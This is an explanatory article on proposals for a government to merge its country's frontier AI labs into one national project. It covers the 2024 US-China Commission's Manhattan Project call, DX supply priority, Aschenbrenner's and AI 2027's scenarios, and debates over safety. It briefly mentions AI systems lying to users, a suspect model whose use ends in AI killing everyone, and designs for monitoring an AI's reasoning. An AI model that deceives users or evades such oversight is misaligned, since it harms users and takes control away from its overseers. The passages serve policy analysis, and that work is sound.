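# State-directed merging of a country's AI labs into one national champion

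## What a state-directed merger of AI labs would be

In a state-directed merger of AI labs, a government combines the staff, computing power and models of two or more frontier labs under one command. A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The United States and China each have several, which compete at home and abroad. Some officials and analysts have proposed that the state merge these labs, or their work, into one organisation. Much of the American discussion goes back to 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work.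 In late 2026, the leading labs in both countries were still separate companies.

### The labs in late 2026

| Lab | Country | Models | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT | Unlisted company under a non-profit foundation; Microsoft is a large shareholder |
| Anthropic | US | Claude | Listed in November 2026; a company of its founders holds a bare majority of votes |
| Google DeepMind | US (based in London) | Gemini | Alphabet, Google's listed parent |
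| Meta | US | Muse | Listed; Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes |
| xAI | US | Grok | SpaceX, listed; Elon Musk holds most votes |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer; Liang Wenfeng founded both |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Listed |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao | Unlisted; the company behind TikTok |
| Tencent | China | Hunyuan | Listed |
| Baidu | China | Ernie | Listed |
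| Xiaomi | China | MiMo | Listed |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Start-up; investors include Alibaba |
| Zhipu | China | GLM | Listed in Hong Kong |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong |

Which labs to include is a matter of judgement, because the frontier moves. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At about the same time, Baidu released a cheaper open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are published so that others can run and modify it. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes how Microsoft and Amazon, better known in AI for their data centres, now build their own models. A government planning a merger would have to decide whether to include them. The labs' programmes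 overlap a good deal. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 44 models between them in 2026, up to 18 November, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). The case for a merger depends partly on whether this overlap is seen as duplication or competition.

A lab's owners may have no say in running it. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% when the company listed its shares. None of that stock carries a vote. Control of the company depends on two other shares. One lets a trust appoint a majority of the board, and the other gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A government that bought out Amazon and Google at the offer price would spend about $308 billion and get no votes unless the terms of the stock changed.

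### What a lab consists of

A lab consists of staff, compute, model weights, data and customers, and a government would find some of these much easier to move than others. Researchers and engineers carry much of the know-how in their heads, and they can resign. Labs often rent their compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity they need to train and run models. Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google for April 2026 to July 2033, and at least $110 billion to Amazon up to April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. SpaceX owes much of its recent growth to renting computing power to other AI companies, according to *Musk wants to merge SpaceX and Tesla* (2026).

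A model's weights are files, so anyone with access can copy them. But putting two finished models of different designs under one owner does not produce a better model. Any technical gain from a merger would have to come from combining the labs' people, methods and chips in the next training run. A lab's training data includes text, code and records of how people use its products. Some of this data is covered by contracts that a new owner would inherit or have to renegotiate.

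A lab's customers are harder to transfer than they seem. Lichtenberg reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee. An order putting Anthropic and OpenAI under one director would therefore reach only part of what Anthropic depends on. The state would also need the cloud companies to cooperate, by contract or by compulsion. American commentators often cite the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, as a means of compulsion.

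### Five arrangements and the definition

In a state-directed merger of AI labs, a government brings the training of at least two frontier labs under one command. Command means the authority to decide which models to train, which chips and people to use, and whether to release the result. It does not depend on who owns the shares.

A government must direct the merger, which excludes ordinary business deals. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, and in October SpaceX and Tesla disclosed that committees of independent directors were studying whether to combine the two companies. Shareholders had asked for the study, according to International Business Times' *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal* (2026). Either deal concentrates a lot under Musk's control, but neither joins two frontier labs, and no government ordered them.

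Governments can draw AI labs closer to the state or to each other in at least five ways. Giving all the compute to one lab or combining labs under one command reduces the number of frontier labs. Buying shares in every lab, taking over a single lab, or requiring labs to pool research leaves that number unchanged, though these measures can change who controls the labs or what the labs know about each other.

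A government could hold shares in every lab without merging them. If the shares carry no vote, it would not even gain control of the labs. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends a passive holding of this kind, in a ring-fenced public fund, and cites reported talks about a 5% stake for the US government in OpenAI. Voting majorities would not by themselves merge the labs either. In 2009 the US Treasury held most of General Motors and a smaller stake in Chrysler, and the two companies kept competing. A shareholder with a majority in both companies could, however, vote to merge them later.

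**Taking over one lab** is nationalization, the transfer of a company's ownership or control to the state. A country with five labs would still have five, one of them state-controlled. The government might later favour its own lab until the others gave up, but that would take further decisions about chips, contracts and licences.

Giving all of a country's AI compute to one lab is hard to classify as a merger. No shares change hands and no companies combine, but the labs without chips could no longer train frontier models and would soon stop being frontier labs, however good their staff. Many of their staff would presumably move to the lab with the chips. The result is a single national project, meaning one organisation that does all of a country's frontier training, whoever owns it, but the country would have reached it by cutting off the other labs instead of merging them. The favoured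 lab would also be a national champion, a company that a government favours in order to compete abroad. A government can back several champions at once, so the term doesn't imply a monopoly.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a scenario of an American national project, which they consider likely and far too dangerous. The US government might centralise all frontier development or champion one developer. They leave open whether the project would be one large effort or several distinct ones within the same organisation. Several teams could compete inside a merged organisation, so long as one authority allocated the chips and decided on release.

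A state could impose a **duty to pool research** on its AI labs. The labs already cooperate a little by choice. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked the US government to mediate such cooperation or at least enable it. Antitrust law, which restricts collusion between competitors, can make this cooperation risky. A legal duty could go further and cover training methods. Each lab would still choose what to train, though their models would probably grow more alike. If the labs replaced their separate training runs with one joint run under one management, they would effectively have merged.

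A state-directed merger would put labs under one command. Washington would leave one separately run American lab if it merged all five, or four if it merged only two. Investors could keep their shares throughout. Washington did something similar in 1976, when it put Penn Central and several other bankrupt north-eastern railways into one new company, Conrail. Labs would count as merged only once the government ran their training as one programme. In 2008 one federal agency took control of both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large mortgage companies, but they remained two businesses with separate staffs. A government could control two AI labs in the same way without merging them.

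### From voluntary agreement to full ownership

State control of AI labs can range from leaving them alone to owning them. Analysts call the middle of this range soft nationalization, in which the state increases its control through contracts, shares, reviews and licences without taking the labs over. At the mild end, a lab agrees to let officials test a model before release. Further along, the law might require labs to report large training runs or host permanent government inspectors. Stronger measures include licences for training, permits for chips and security clearances for staff. A government can go on to claim seats on the board, a say in choosing the chief executive, or a "golden share", a single share with a veto over major decisions. Majority ownership comes next, and then full purchase. Officials can combine these measures and stop at any point.

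Those who expect Washington to rely on inspections, licences and contracts rather than buy the labs point to the cost of a purchase. Some of the companies are worth more than a trillion dollars, and a lab such as Google DeepMind is so closely tied to its parent's business that removing it would damage both. If the milder measures already meet the government's security concerns, a purchase would add expense and lawsuits for little extra control. That assumption is the argument's weak point, since a crisis could convince officials that the milder measures had failed.

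The term "soft nationalization" can also mislead, because close regulation is not usually considered nationalization. Drug makers need licences and American nuclear plants have resident inspectors, but few people would call either industry nationalized. A government contract alone is even weaker evidence of nationalization. The term fits best when the government's combined powers mean that officials, rather than the company, make the main decisions. Kalash uses "nationalization" more loosely, to include equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on public purchasing, and holds that the nationalization of AI has already begun. Under the stricter definition, those are steps in soft nationalization.

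The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) makes the distinction between ownership and control central. On this view the important matters are who has custody of a model, who may use it and who decides on its release, and a government can take over all of these while the shareholders stay in place. The article sets out a likely American sequence:

1. The government gains visibility, through reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters.
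2. It makes some activities conditional on its permission, such as high-risk deployments or the release of weights.
3. It integrates labs into its operations, with classified development, priority access to chips and power, and some direction over how labs use their capacity.
4. If all this falls short, or a crisis intervenes, it considers an outright takeover.

A government can exert control over an AI lab without owning it, as a dispute in 2026 showed. The US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 over a reported method of bypassing the model's safeguards. Anthropic, which remained a private company, had judged the model ready for release and maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials. The Cairo Review infers that cloud providers may become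 a third party to such decisions, alongside the lab and the state, and that nobody has settled which of them makes the final decision.

For China, the same article uses the term "state steering" instead. Beijing can influence a private lab through party channels, data rules, model registration, public purchasing and compute allocation, so it has less need to own one. Ownership could also backfire, because a lab that lost its best researchers to bureaucracy could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing.

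A government's place on this range does not determine how many labs its country has. The government could own several labs outright and keep them competing, or persuade private labs to merge without buying a share.

### Poles, and two ways of counting them

The number of labs can affect how many independent powers will have advanced AI. An actor counts as one of these powers, or "poles", only if it both has advanced AI and can make its own decisions without another actor's consent. The term comes from the study of international relations, where a world with several great powers is called multipolar.

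The table above lists five candidates from the United States, but they count as one if we count by country instead of by company. The right count depends on whether Washington can stop or redirect the labs when it wants to, and the Fable 5 restriction suggests that it sometimes can. A lab may also need the consent of other companies. Anthropic states in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A company in that position can depend on its rivals for the chips to run its models, even if it trains the best model in the world.

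The effect of a merger therefore depends on who controls the labs beforehand. Combining labs that actually make their own decisions removes independent actors, while combining labs over which a government already has the final say rearranges the work inside one pole. Soft nationalization can also reduce the number of poles, and this would be harder to notice than a merger because every company stays in business.

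Open-weight models complicate both counts. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model without permission, and no government can recall every copy. A small state or a company with such a model gains some independence, but it still relies on others for advanced chips and, unless it can train its own models, for newer ones.

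## The 2024 US-China Commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects American national security. Party leaders in both houses choose its twelve members, who hold hearings and publish a report with recommendations every year. The Commission cannot pass laws, fund programmes or give orders to agencies, so its advice has effect only if Congress or the president acts on it.

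All twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) in November 2024. They selected ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important. In the first of these, they asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The vote was on the whole report, which also covered Taiwan, batteries and unsafe consumer goods, so it does not show how many members would have backed the AGI programme alone.

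The Commission recommended that Congress do two things. The first was to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others", and the money to fund them. Congress normally approves funding one year at a time, and a company is more willing to build a data centre for a customer that can commit for longer. The second was to have the secretary of defense give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for supplies.

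The recommendation includes no budget, director or timetable. It refers to companies in the plural and does not order them to merge. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, described it as a matter of "contract vehicles with AI companies" and said the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. In his view, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme were also contracts with industry.

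To turn the Commission's proposal into a merger, Congress would have to put the labs' training under one director. It would also have to stop the labs from running their own frontier training alongside the joint effort, or at least make government money conditional on their stopping. Within days of the proposal, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who joined the White House science office the following year, raised three questions the Commission had not addressed in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*: whether the top companies would be merged, who would choose between their different technical approaches, and whether their many foreign employees could take part.

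### How a DX rating works

A DX rating gives an order first claim on scarce goods under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules based on the Defense Production Act. Most Pentagon contracts carry a lower rating, called DO. According to the Department of Defense (2022) list of DX programmes, a supplier that cannot otherwise meet its delivery dates must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then ordinary commercial ones. Only the secretary of defense can approve a DX rating.

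Suppose a chipmaker can deliver 100,000 processors in June. A cloud company has ordered 80,000, and a project with a DX rating has ordered 60,000. The project gets all 60,000, while the cloud company gets 40,000 and waits for the rest. Suppliers at every level of the chipmaker's supply chain must also put the project's parts first. The rating has no effect if there are enough chips in June to fill every order.

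The Pentagon normally gives the rating to specific programmes. *Subpart 5211.6* of the Navy's purchasing rules lists missile defence, the submarines that carry Trident nuclear missiles and the president's helicopters, among others. "Items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" is much vaguer and could cover anything from a few government training runs to most of the advanced chips sold in the United States.

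Under *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules, all DX orders have equal priority. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all held DX contracts, their chip orders would take priority over those of banks and car makers, but not over each other's. If only one of them held such a contract, the other two would wait behind it for new chips, and a long shortage could leave the country with a single national project without a merger. The Commission left the choice of contractors to the executive branch.

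Ball notes that the rating does not allow the government to seize private property, but he thinks it would give the government priority access to every processor Nvidia sells, the processors already in American data centres, and the labs' models. He considers this close to command and control of the economy. Even on this broad reading, though, the government would have to order and pay for computing time, and the rating would not put an official in charge of a lab.

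### The evidence for a Chinese race

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", in a story that ThePrint carried. He was also advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. The report's long chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) sets out the Commission's evidence on Chinese AI, and very little of that evidence supports Helberg's claim.

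The Commission found the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power, cloud services and AI models. It cited engineers who said Chinese companies were at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who said they were two years behind. Some analysts thought Baidu and Zhipu had roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 by June 2024, though better American models were already on the way. About 50 Chinese companies were developing models. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained that there were too many and that they wasted computing power. An official in Beijing could have used his complaint to argue for a merger, but the complaint also suggests that no merger had taken place.

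The chapter does describe heavy state involvement. Beijing had planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. It was also linking data centres into a national computing network, with about $6.2 billion from the government and more than $28 billion from other investors. In a sample of 119 AI-related Chinese military contracts from 2020, 38% were for autonomous vehicles and 17% for intelligence and surveillance systems. A country could want these things without trying to build AGI, and Ball doubts that a very large general model would drive many of the military uses.

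On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the report mentioned AGI only where the Commission recommended that the United States race to build it. He found no evidence in the report that China was racing to build AGI. He noted that China's 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030, which he considered an ordinary growth target, far below what a government would expect if it foresaw AGI.

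Lovely also found technical mistakes. The Commission referred to a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI a model. More seriously, its definition of AGI was inconsistent. It covered systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched people would meet the first half and fail the second, so officials could disagree about whether the programme had succeeded.

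Ball had also noticed that AGI was absent from the rest of the report, and he suspected that some of its authors had inserted the proposal to test public reaction. He based this partly on the proposal's odd wording, especially "usurp the sharpest human minds", but the Commission's published text has "surpass", which is less odd. He had a stronger reason in the fact that the Commission gave almost no explanation for its most ambitious proposal.

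The Commission could answer some of this criticism. It had received classified briefings and could put sensitive findings in a classified annex, so there may be better evidence that is not public. Some Chinese companies also said they wanted AGI, including DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named it as the company's aim in interviews. But the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests a state programme, and one company's ambition does not show that China has one. Lovely argued only that the Commission had failed to show that China was in a race, leaving open the possibility that it was. Helberg had not replied to Lovely's request for comment by the time of publication.

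Kuiken later gave a defence that did not need such evidence. He told Axios that Americans should assume China might surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had moved ahead. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made this more persuasive, since it showed that a Chinese lab could advance faster than many Americans had expected. The argument is a sensible reason for caution, but it is too flexible to justify a crash programme, because no discovery about China could count against it. If Chinese labs look weak, one can always assume, as Kuiken said he did, that their best work is hidden.

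Lovely worries that claims of this kind can start the race they describe. He compares them to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. According to later intelligence, the Soviets had four, while the United States had dozens. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Kuiken thinks such fears are misplaced because he believes an AI arms race is already under way.

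The Hoover Institution lists Kuiken as a member of the national security advisory council at Anthropic, one of the companies that such a programme might pay. Anthropic set up the council in August 2025, nine months after the report, so his membership cannot explain the original proposal, but it is relevant to his more recent arguments.

### How the Manhattan Project was organised

The Manhattan Project combined a single command with many contractors, so people with different plans for AI can cite it. Early in 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton brought teams working on nuclear chain reactions at Columbia and Princeton to a new laboratory in Chicago. This was probably the part of the project most like a merger of labs, but the teams belonged to universities and already depended on government money. In September the army put one officer, Leslie Groves, in charge of the whole project. Within days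 he obtained authority to use the highest wartime priority for materials, which was similar to the DX rating the Commission later proposed using.

Kuiken is right that the Manhattan Project worked through contracts. Groves relied on large companies to build and run the plants. DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. None of the companies merged, and they continued their other business after the war.

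The comparison is flawed because DuPont had no bomb programme of its own before Groves approached it. The government hired companies to do something new, and it controlled the design and schedule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already train frontier models with private money, and each has its own methods and customers. If Washington only gave them all contracts, it would be funding several competing projects. To create an organisation like Groves's, it would have to take over decisions that the companies now make themselves.

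The Manhattan Project pursued several technical approaches under Groves's command. It used three methods of enriching uranium at Oak Ridge and made plutonium in reactors at Hanford. When the scientists at Los Alamos learned in the summer of 1944 that their simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised the lab around a harder one. A merged AI lab could also pursue several approaches at once. But Groves had a clear goal and a decisive test of success, while AI researchers disagree about what would count as AGI. The merged lab's director might close a promising line of work because it seemed unlikely to succeed, and no rival lab would be there to continue it.

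The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or over $30 billion in today's money. More than four-fifths went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only about 4% on Los Alamos. Frontier AI is somewhat similar, since data centres take much of the money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his own plan for a government project five months before the Commission's report. He thought that single data centres might cost $100 billion or more. Ball doubted in 2024 that anyone would need them, but companies have since signed contracts on that scale.

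Kuiken estimated that the Commission's programme would cost $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. He gave the estimate in May 2025 at an event that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, announced as *Maintaining America's AI Edge* (2025). His upper figure is close to the cost of the original Manhattan Project but small beside the labs' own spending, such as Anthropic's commitments of at least $231 billion to Google and Amazon. With Kuiken's budget, the government would be a large customer of the labs and could perhaps pay for some training runs that they would not otherwise attempt, but it could not afford to replace their private funding.

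The army was the only customer for the atomic bomb, whereas an AI lab sells to millions of people and companies, whose payments help fund its next model. A government that merged the labs would have to keep serving those customers or find the money elsewhere. Ball compares AI to electricity and computers, which armies need but the rest of society also relies on, and finds it hard to imagine a Manhattan Project for either.

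Secrecy is another reason people give for a single command. Gladstone AI, a company that studied how such a project might work, reported in 2025 that Chinese spies had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. It relied on interviews with lab staff, intelligence officers and others, so the claim is hard for outsiders to check. If the claim is right, the labs need much better security, but they don't necessarily need to merge. During the Manhattan Project, Groves divided his workers into sealed groups and had the army guard them, but Soviet agents still got the plutonium bomb's design out of Los Alamos.

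### What followed

The commissioners kept promoting their report in early 2025. Axios reported in February that Congress was busy with its budget, though it expected more work on specific legislation. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice-chair, said at the May event that the government needed to change how it buys technology. He still expected private companies to produce most advances.

Some members of Congress adopted the Commission's view of China. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). He also promoted a bill to stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models. The bill would affect what agencies buy, but not how American labs are organised.

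The Commission later took up other subjects as well. Its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) has chapters on Chinese exports, supply chains and electric power, and that year it also asked Congress to adopt a national goal of leading in quantum computing by 2030. In March 2026 its researchers repeated the 2024 definition of AGI in *Two Loops* (2026), but they focused on how China uses AI in industry. They argued that Chinese factories that adopt cheap open-weight models produce data that can improve later models, and that this loop depends less and less on the most advanced chips. Limiting the chips China can use for training might therefore not stop it from gaining an advantage. If the researchers are right, an American merger aimed at reaching AGI first would do little about this part of the competition. That June, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) discussed a similar contrast between a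 Chinese effort to integrate AI into the economy and an American push for AGI.

In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It is the federal programme most like the one the Commission wanted, at least in its rhetoric. The department runs 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Under the order, it will link their supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models on that data, and build AI agents that can plan experiments and test hypotheses. The aim is to speed up research in fields such as energy, materials and medicine.

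Presidential orders cannot appropriate money, so the mission depends on the department's funding from Congress. Congress had already provided $150 million in its 2025 budget law for AI models built on the department's scientific data. In December 2025 the department announced investments of about $320 million, roughly 3% of the low end of Kuiken's estimate. A budget of that size can pay for specialised scientific models, but it is far too small to train general models that compete with those of the leading labs.

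That month 24 organisations signed agreements to work with the department on the mission. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia. Meta was not in that first group. The agreements let the organisations offer models, chips and expertise to government scientists, and each lab kept control of its staff and training runs.

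## Plans for a single American project and the arguments over them

The Commission did not specify how the US government would merge several labs into one. Other writers have described the steps in detail, though most were predicting or preparing for a merger rather than advocating it. The debate over whether one project would be safer than several developed around their forecasts.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of "The Project"

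OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. He had earlier written an internal memo criticising the company's security, according to Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, the Gladstone AI report that also warned of Chinese spies in every lab. That June he published a long online essay, *Situational Awareness*. Fortune (2025) likens its purpose to that of George Kennan's "Long Telegram", the 1946 message in which an American diplomat warned Washington about the Soviet Union. The essay deals with a merger in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*. Aschenbrenner thought it absurd to expect the government to let a start-up build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He expected roughly this sequence:

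1. By 2025 or 2026, AI outperforms people with doctorates at solving problems and brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year.
2. A frightening event changes minds in Washington. An AI system might help amateurs make a biological weapon, for example, or officials might discover how deeply Chinese spies have penetrated the labs.
3. In 2026 or 2027, officials begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.
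4. The labs, the big cloud companies and the government form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts. The labs "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's), and Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power.
5. Between late 2026 and 2028, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and the project builds a trillion-dollar computing cluster.
6. The project achieves superintelligence by 2030.

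The fourth step, in which the labs merge, is the vaguest. Aschenbrenner compared the labs' future relationship with the Pentagon to that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. But those are separate companies that bid against each other, so the government could have the same relationship with five separate labs. His precedent for a voluntary merger was a set of promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which were a much smaller concession than giving up their independence. He did not explain what officials would do if a lab refused to merge.

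Harris and Harris doubted that Washington could pay for the whole project, because they expected cloud companies to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. They suggested that private investors keep funding the work and receive profits from any models that the project could safely sell. The project might divide the profits according to what each lab was worth when the labs merged. If one lab was worth $900 billion and another $300 billion, their investors would get three-quarters and one-quarter. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have less reason to fund. Harris and Harris admitted that such a deal could give the largest labs too much influence over their regulators.

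Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and money have so far held up better than his forecasts about politics. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that by 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was doing better than PhD-level experts on advanced science questions. Spending also rose sharply. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* treats Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI and its partners, as a step towards Aschenbrenner's project. As a share of the economy, the yearly investment committed to Stargate, about $100 billion, roughly matches peak annual spending on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. But Stargate's money is private and supports one lab against its competitors. If investors will pay for data centres on this scale, the government has one less reason to step in.

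The Commission called for a Manhattan Project about two years earlier than Aschenbrenner had expected officials to start discussing one. But by late 2026 the labs had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. His timeline runs to 2028, so his main forecast could still come true.

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner as expecting American labs to leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can easily check this prediction. Harris and Harris mention a former Google engineer who took trade secrets for Chinese companies, but prosecutors had charged him before Aschenbrenner's essay came out. Spies may also have got into a lab without finding anything as important as Aschenbrenner feared.

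### Two mergers in AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about how superintelligence might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. The story has two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, each the leading lab in its country. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say that much of the story is guesswork.

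In the story, China merges its labs first. By mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader starts to nationalise AI research and makes the companies share information. At first they exchange only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own work. By the end of the year they share model weights and divide tasks between their data centres, so one site might train a new model while another prepares data for it. After about a year, the best researchers all belong to one group led by DeepCent.

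The government also builds a "Centralized Development Zone" at the Tianwan nuclear power station, with a huge data centre and guarded homes and offices for the researchers. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go there. In reality, China's leading labs were still separate companies in late 2026, so the scenario at least placed their merger too early.

The American government moves more slowly. In late 2026 the Pentagon gives OpenBrain a contract with a DX rating, the supply priority the Commission had recommended. In February 2027 the president receives a memo whose options include nationalization. His advisers from the technology industry warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for stricter security. Chinese spies then steal OpenBrain's best model, and military and intelligence staff join the company's security team.

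In the scenario AI 2027, the White House has a contingency plan by August 2027 to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from the American rivals of OpenBrain, the fictional leading lab, and give them to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the rivals' chief executives resist, though the government might win them over by offering them a place in the project. In October, after a leak about a dangerous new model, government officials join OpenBrain's executives on a committee that oversees the company.

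The story's figures for August 2027 show that a merger can do little for a country short of chips, because it only pools the chips the country already has. DeepCent controls almost all of China's AI compute, but that is only 10% of the world's. OpenBrain has 20%, and all the American companies together have 70%. DeepCent works at about half OpenBrain's pace. The American plan would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%, increasing its compute advantage over DeepCent from 2:1 to 5:1.

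AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect model, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, humanity survives. According to the website's summary of that ending, the United States combines its leading projects, brings in outside researchers to help and switches to a kind of model whose reasoning people can monitor. This is not evidence for a merger, because the better outcome might have come from the outside researchers or the easier monitoring. The authors say they are not recommending this ending.

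### Ending rival training without a takeover

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that Washington has already decided on a single project, and asks how to make it less dangerous. She takes no position on whether it should happen or how likely it is. Her paper is mostly about the project's design, but a footnote explains how the government might create it without buying a lab. The government could use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts for the project, and then direct scarce chips and data centres to it, leaving other labs with too few for frontier training.

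Suppose a frontier model needs 100,000 chips for four months. A lab left with 10,000 chips would need 40 months, and the model would be out of date long before it was finished. The lab could still sell its existing models if it kept enough chips to run them. Hastings-Woodhouse calls the result a de facto ban on outside training. She thinks the law, read literally, appears to allow it, but notes that people dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

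Much of her design is meant to recreate, inside one organisation, the checks that rival labs and outside regulators might otherwise provide. Technical teams would report to the leadership every few months, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a set list. For emergencies, she suggests a channel like CRITIC, the American system for sending urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

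Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject new training runs. Staff could report concerns through a protected channel, and either staff or leadership could trigger a pause. The team estimating the risk of catastrophe would be separate from the people responsible for reducing it. The project would also follow foreign AI programmes, develop ways to verify an international agreement, and limit how much research it handed over to AI systems.

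These safeguards would depend on the same government that wanted the project to succeed. A board with a legal veto is stronger than an advisory panel, but Congress could change the law or the president could appoint members who rarely objected.

### Less competition at home, perhaps more abroad

A lab that spends three months on extra tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Aschenbrenner worried that competition would make all the labs rush through the most dangerous period, when AI begins to improve itself. A single project would have no American rival and could use some of its lead over China to work on safety.

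Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examine this claim in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They agree that one project would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but they aren't sure by how much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow separate labs down. Competition can also improve safety, because labs look for faults in each other's models and want to appear responsible.

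Readers debated the essay at length on the forum LessWrong, under *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*. One reader said he had seen no sign of labs competing to be safer. By 2025 he was more pessimistic, because companies had released models that plainly lied to users, and many people, including him, had used them anyway. Davidson agreed that this was a reason to expect less pressure for safety from customers. He did not think an ordinary government project would do much better, though a well-designed one might.

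A merger's effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead, and a merger brings American AGI forward by three months. If China does not react, the lead grows to a year, and the project can spend more of it on testing. If China merges its own labs and also gains three months, the lead is still nine months, and both countries have less time to prepare.

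Hadshar and Davidson expect China to react to a merger. One reader objected that China's reasons for stealing a model should depend on what the model can do, not on how many American labs there are. They replied that China would take a merger as a sign that the United States considered AGI decisive and meant to dominate. Harris and Harris also think that China would speed up and try to disrupt an American project, but they doubt that it could try much harder than it already does. In that case, the United States would lose little by provoking it. But China may have plenty of room to speed up if Lovely is right that the Commission failed to show that China is racing to AGI.

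### Security at a single site

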